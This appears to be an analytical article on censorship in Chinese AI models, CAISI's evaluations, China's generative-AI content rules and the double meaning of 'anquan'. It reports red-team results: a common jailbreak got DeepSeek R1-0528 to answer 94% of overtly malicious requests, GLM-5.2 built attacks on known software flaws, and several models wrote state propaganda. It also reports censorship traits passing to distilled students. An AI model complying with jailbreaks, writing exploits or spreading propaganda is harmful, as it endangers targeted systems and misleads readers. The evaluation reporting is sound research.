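Arbabi and Kerschbaum got the opposite result. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama on mixtures of answers from Claude and DeepSeek's hosted R1, with R1 supplying 25% to 100% of the answers. The larger R1's share, the further the trained model's answers about China departed from those of other models, and the change was detectable after one pass through the training data. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, likewise reported research finding that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit some of its silence on sensitive subjects.

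The subject of the training answers may explain the conflict. Arbabi and Kerschbaum deliberately trained their student on R1's evasive answers about China, so it had examples of censorship to learn from. CTGT was building a model for financial work such as pricing options, where Tiananmen rarely comes up. It still expected the student to pick up some censorship through "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. The student did not, but CTGT tested only one teacher and one student and did not establish why. Its result is much more encouraging for a bank that distils a Chinese model's financial reasoning than for a publisher that distils its answers about history.

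Even a few political answers in the training data might be enough to pass on the Party's line. Jarvis AI reports that Aleph Alpha found that line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Aleph Alpha blames training examples that Nvidia generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models, about 3,500 out of 9.3 million. That is a very small share for so large an effect, and Aleph Alpha has not shown that those examples caused it. Nvidia could test this by retraining the model without them and asking the same questions.

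## Whether CAISI presented Chinese "AI safety" as ideological control

CAISI's scores measure how often a Chinese model repeats the Party's positions. Some commentators go further and claim that Chinese officials and companies mainly mean ideological control when they talk about "AI safety". People could easily attribute that claim to CAISI, since it tests Chinese models for the American government and has published evidence of censorship in them. If CAISI had made this claim, American officials could cite a government laboratory when dismissing Chinese proposals on AI risk.

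### What CAISI published

NIST wrote of "censorship" and "CCP narratives" in its release on DeepSeek's models, and of censorship again in its note on Kimi K2 Thinking. Neither text contains the word "safety" or discusses what Chinese officials or companies mean by it. CAISI might have defined Chinese safety in political terms in the full DeepSeek report, which is much longer, but none of the critics discussed below quotes such a definition.

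NIST also kept its political findings separate from those on ordinary dangers such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, which included no political test, used the word "safeguards" for a model's refusals of dangerous requests about hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI called these results "mixed". This grading suggests that CAISI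 did not see safety in Chinese models as only censorship.

CAISI came closest to presenting Chinese "AI safety" as ideological control in its DeepSeek evaluation, which grouped security and censorship together as shortcomings that may put Americans at risk. That treats Chinese censorship as a security problem for the United States, but it is not a claim about what China means by safety. Lutnick did not mention Chinese safety work in his statement either.

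### What Chinese rules require

The larger claim has a basis in Chinese rules. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", the official list of political and social values. The Measures forbid content that incites subversion of state power, promotes separatism or harms the country's image. The same article of the Measures also requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China.

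Before launching a chatbot, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes this as a requirement for the regulator's approval. A national standard for the checks took effect on 1 November 2025. According to China Media Project, developers must filter their training data and test whether the model gives "safe" answers to a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must cover every language the service supports and be updated at least once a month.

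The standard lists 31 risks for these questions to cover. Violations of core socialist values come first, and include undermining national unity, promoting extremism and endangering national security. Most of the list is less political. In the version that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024, eight risks came under core socialist values. The rest covered discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

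That version also set limits on refusals. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second group included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making its model silent on politics. The model had to discuss China acceptably. This fits the Party's older idea of "guiding public opinion", which China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) traces to the aftermath of the Tiananmen massacre and distinguishes from simple censorship. Counting repeated talking points, as CAISI did, suits such a system better than counting refusals would.

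Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard show how far the political category can stretch. One of the bodies behind the standard helped to write them. China Media Project found that they test whether a model recognises:

- advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power
- Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity"
- academic research or public art as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism".

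These samples are good evidence of how people close to the drafting read the rules, but weaker evidence of what the CAC enforces, because each developer writes its own question bank and the samples are not part of the standard.

### One word for safety and security

Part of the dispute comes from translation. The Chinese phrase for AI safety is *rengong zhineng anquan*, and *anquan* means both safety, as in road safety, and security, as in national security. English-speaking AI researchers usually separate the two, using "safety" for preventing a system from causing harm and "security" for protecting it from attackers. A Chinese regulator can list a question about Taiwan and a question about medical advice as *anquan* risks without appearing to mix separate topics.

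*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and either word alone can mislead. "AI safety" may lead an English reader to expect a document only about dangerous machines, when it also covers political topics such as Taiwan. "AI security" may make a document about loss of control sound like one about policing. When 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on *anquan* in December 2024, the official English version used both words, "AI safety and security".

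### Who makes the argument

China Media Project made the most detailed case that Chinese "AI safety" meant ideological control in the summer of 2025, before CAISI had published any evaluation of a Chinese model. It was responding to Western researchers who thought Chinese and international views of AI safety were converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the December 2024 pledge as a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and US developers on guarding against catastrophe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

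China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, and inferred that the pledge probably shared the standard's political priorities. The inference is weak, because a company that must meet the content rules to do business in China has good reason to help write them, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Its work on the standard shows that it accepts political control as part of *anquan*, but not that it means little else by the word.

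China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes alongside government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM-4.5 denied that any such process existed. These few answers reflect the content rules, or something like them, but cannot show whether the same companies also test for other dangers. China Media Project concedes that some of the 31 risks match international standards, but concludes that the Chinese state puts political security first.

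The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, goes further. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article on its site The Strategist, says China has adopted a definition of AI safety that "prioritises regime security above human wellbeing". That is close to the claim people might attribute to CAISI, but the article's evidence concerns what the Chinese state does with AI, including automated censorship, surveillance in prisons and software that helps to draft indictments. Those practices would be just as serious if China's safety standards never mentioned politics. ASPI is also arguing about what the term should mean, since it wants democracies to widen their own definition of AI safety to cover abuse by governments.

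American politicians have mostly attacked censorship in Chinese models without discussing Chinese ideas of safety. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, accused DeepSeek of covertly censoring information "pursuant to Chinese law". According to Taiwan News, the committee distinguished the service filter from biases built into the model. A year later, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee were less precise. In the Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), they said that Chinese models were "trained by China's censorship regime", although companies train the models under rules that the state sets.

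The two chairmen's joint report of November 2026 is mainly about dependence on Chinese AI. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at great expense. They warn that the models' developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and cite NIST on the hacking ability of a model from Z.ai. Neither IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) nor Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) mentions CAISI's censorship scores in its account of the report, though the report itself may use them. IANS quotes the chairmen's phrase "AI shaped by the CCP", which describes who influences the models and does not define safety.

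The office of Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, did connect CAISI's political tests with the word "safety." In August 2026, Khanna complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. In the headline of its press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), his office called this a gap in assessing the "safety" of Chinese models. It was using the word to cover political content, much as Chinese regulators do, although Khanna wants to expose the Party's line and the regulators want models to follow it. CAISI had described the same kind of result as censorship.

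### What a refusal can mean

The two senses of safety are also hard to separate in a model's behaviour, because a refusal can look the same whether the developer meant to prevent harm or to protect the Party. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets and asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting them. They worded each request in four ways, from a bare instruction to one that cast the model as a news influencer. A judging model counted posts that repeated the claim or made it worse as compliance, but not refusals or toned-down posts.

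Kimi K3 looked safe by this measure, complying 25% of the time, less often than any model except Anthropic's three. But a model might comply rarely because it recognises propaganda or because it avoids political subjects. Quelle and colleagues therefore made two further sets of requests, one using 50 harmless political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and one using 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests.

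| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |

The figures are compliance rates. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote nearly every harmless post and promoted two thirds of an authoritarian state's harmful propaganda, but it complied with only 18% of requests to post documented criticism of China. General caution therefore doesn't explain the low rate.

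Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer, but this filter explains only part of the drop in compliance. Even if the model had written every blocked post, its compliance would have risen only to about 52%, far below its 88% on harmless facts. Kimi K3 also described a state-backed claim to the user as false or questionable in 74% of its answers, which avoiding politics would not explain. Its low score on propaganda therefore seems to reflect some real protection as well as censorship.

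GLM 5.2 has little of either. It wrote 92% of the requested posts critical of China and 76% of the requested propaganda, although its maker, Z.ai, signed the December 2024 pledge and sells chatbots under the same content rules as DeepSeek. Its predecessor from a year earlier, GLM-4.5, had denied that Taiwan democratised. Ozerov also found that the rules do not make every Chinese model defend the government. The Interim Measures govern services offered to the public in China, so a developer could in principle apply some of the political control only in its Chinese service and release a franker model abroad. Quelle and colleagues tested only in English, and GLM 5.2 might have been less frank in Chinese.

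*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* offers a simpler check by matching questions about China with questions about other countries. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart. This standard is easy to meet when many models are tested, but the result does show that a general dislike of controversy can't explain the refusals. CAISI's safeguards tests avoid most of this difficulty because they ask about hacking and biology, and a refusal to write malware, for example, does not protect the Party's account of history.

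### Chinese work on other dangers

Chinese institutions also study AI safety risks other than the loss of ideological control. The CAC, which administers the political content rules, oversaw the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, also tests models for dangers other than forbidden political content. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

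Essays and frameworks are easy to publish, and the framework is voluntary guidance, whereas a company that fails the content checks cannot legally launch its chatbot in China. This difference is the best argument for China Media Project's view that politics comes first. But it is weaker evidence of insincerity than it might seem, since CAISI's testing agreements with American developers are voluntary too. The Party also has no obvious propaganda motive for telling its officials, in its own theory journal, that AI might escape control.

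The evidence supports a limited version of the claim, which is that Chinese regulators include ideological control in what they call AI safety and enforce that part more strictly than the parts about weapons or loss of control. China Media Project's reading of the standard is close to this version. ASPI's version is harder to establish because ASPI ranks the state's aims across the whole field using evidence mostly about surveillance and censorship. Neither version is a CAISI finding, as CAISI's published results concern how models answer political questions.
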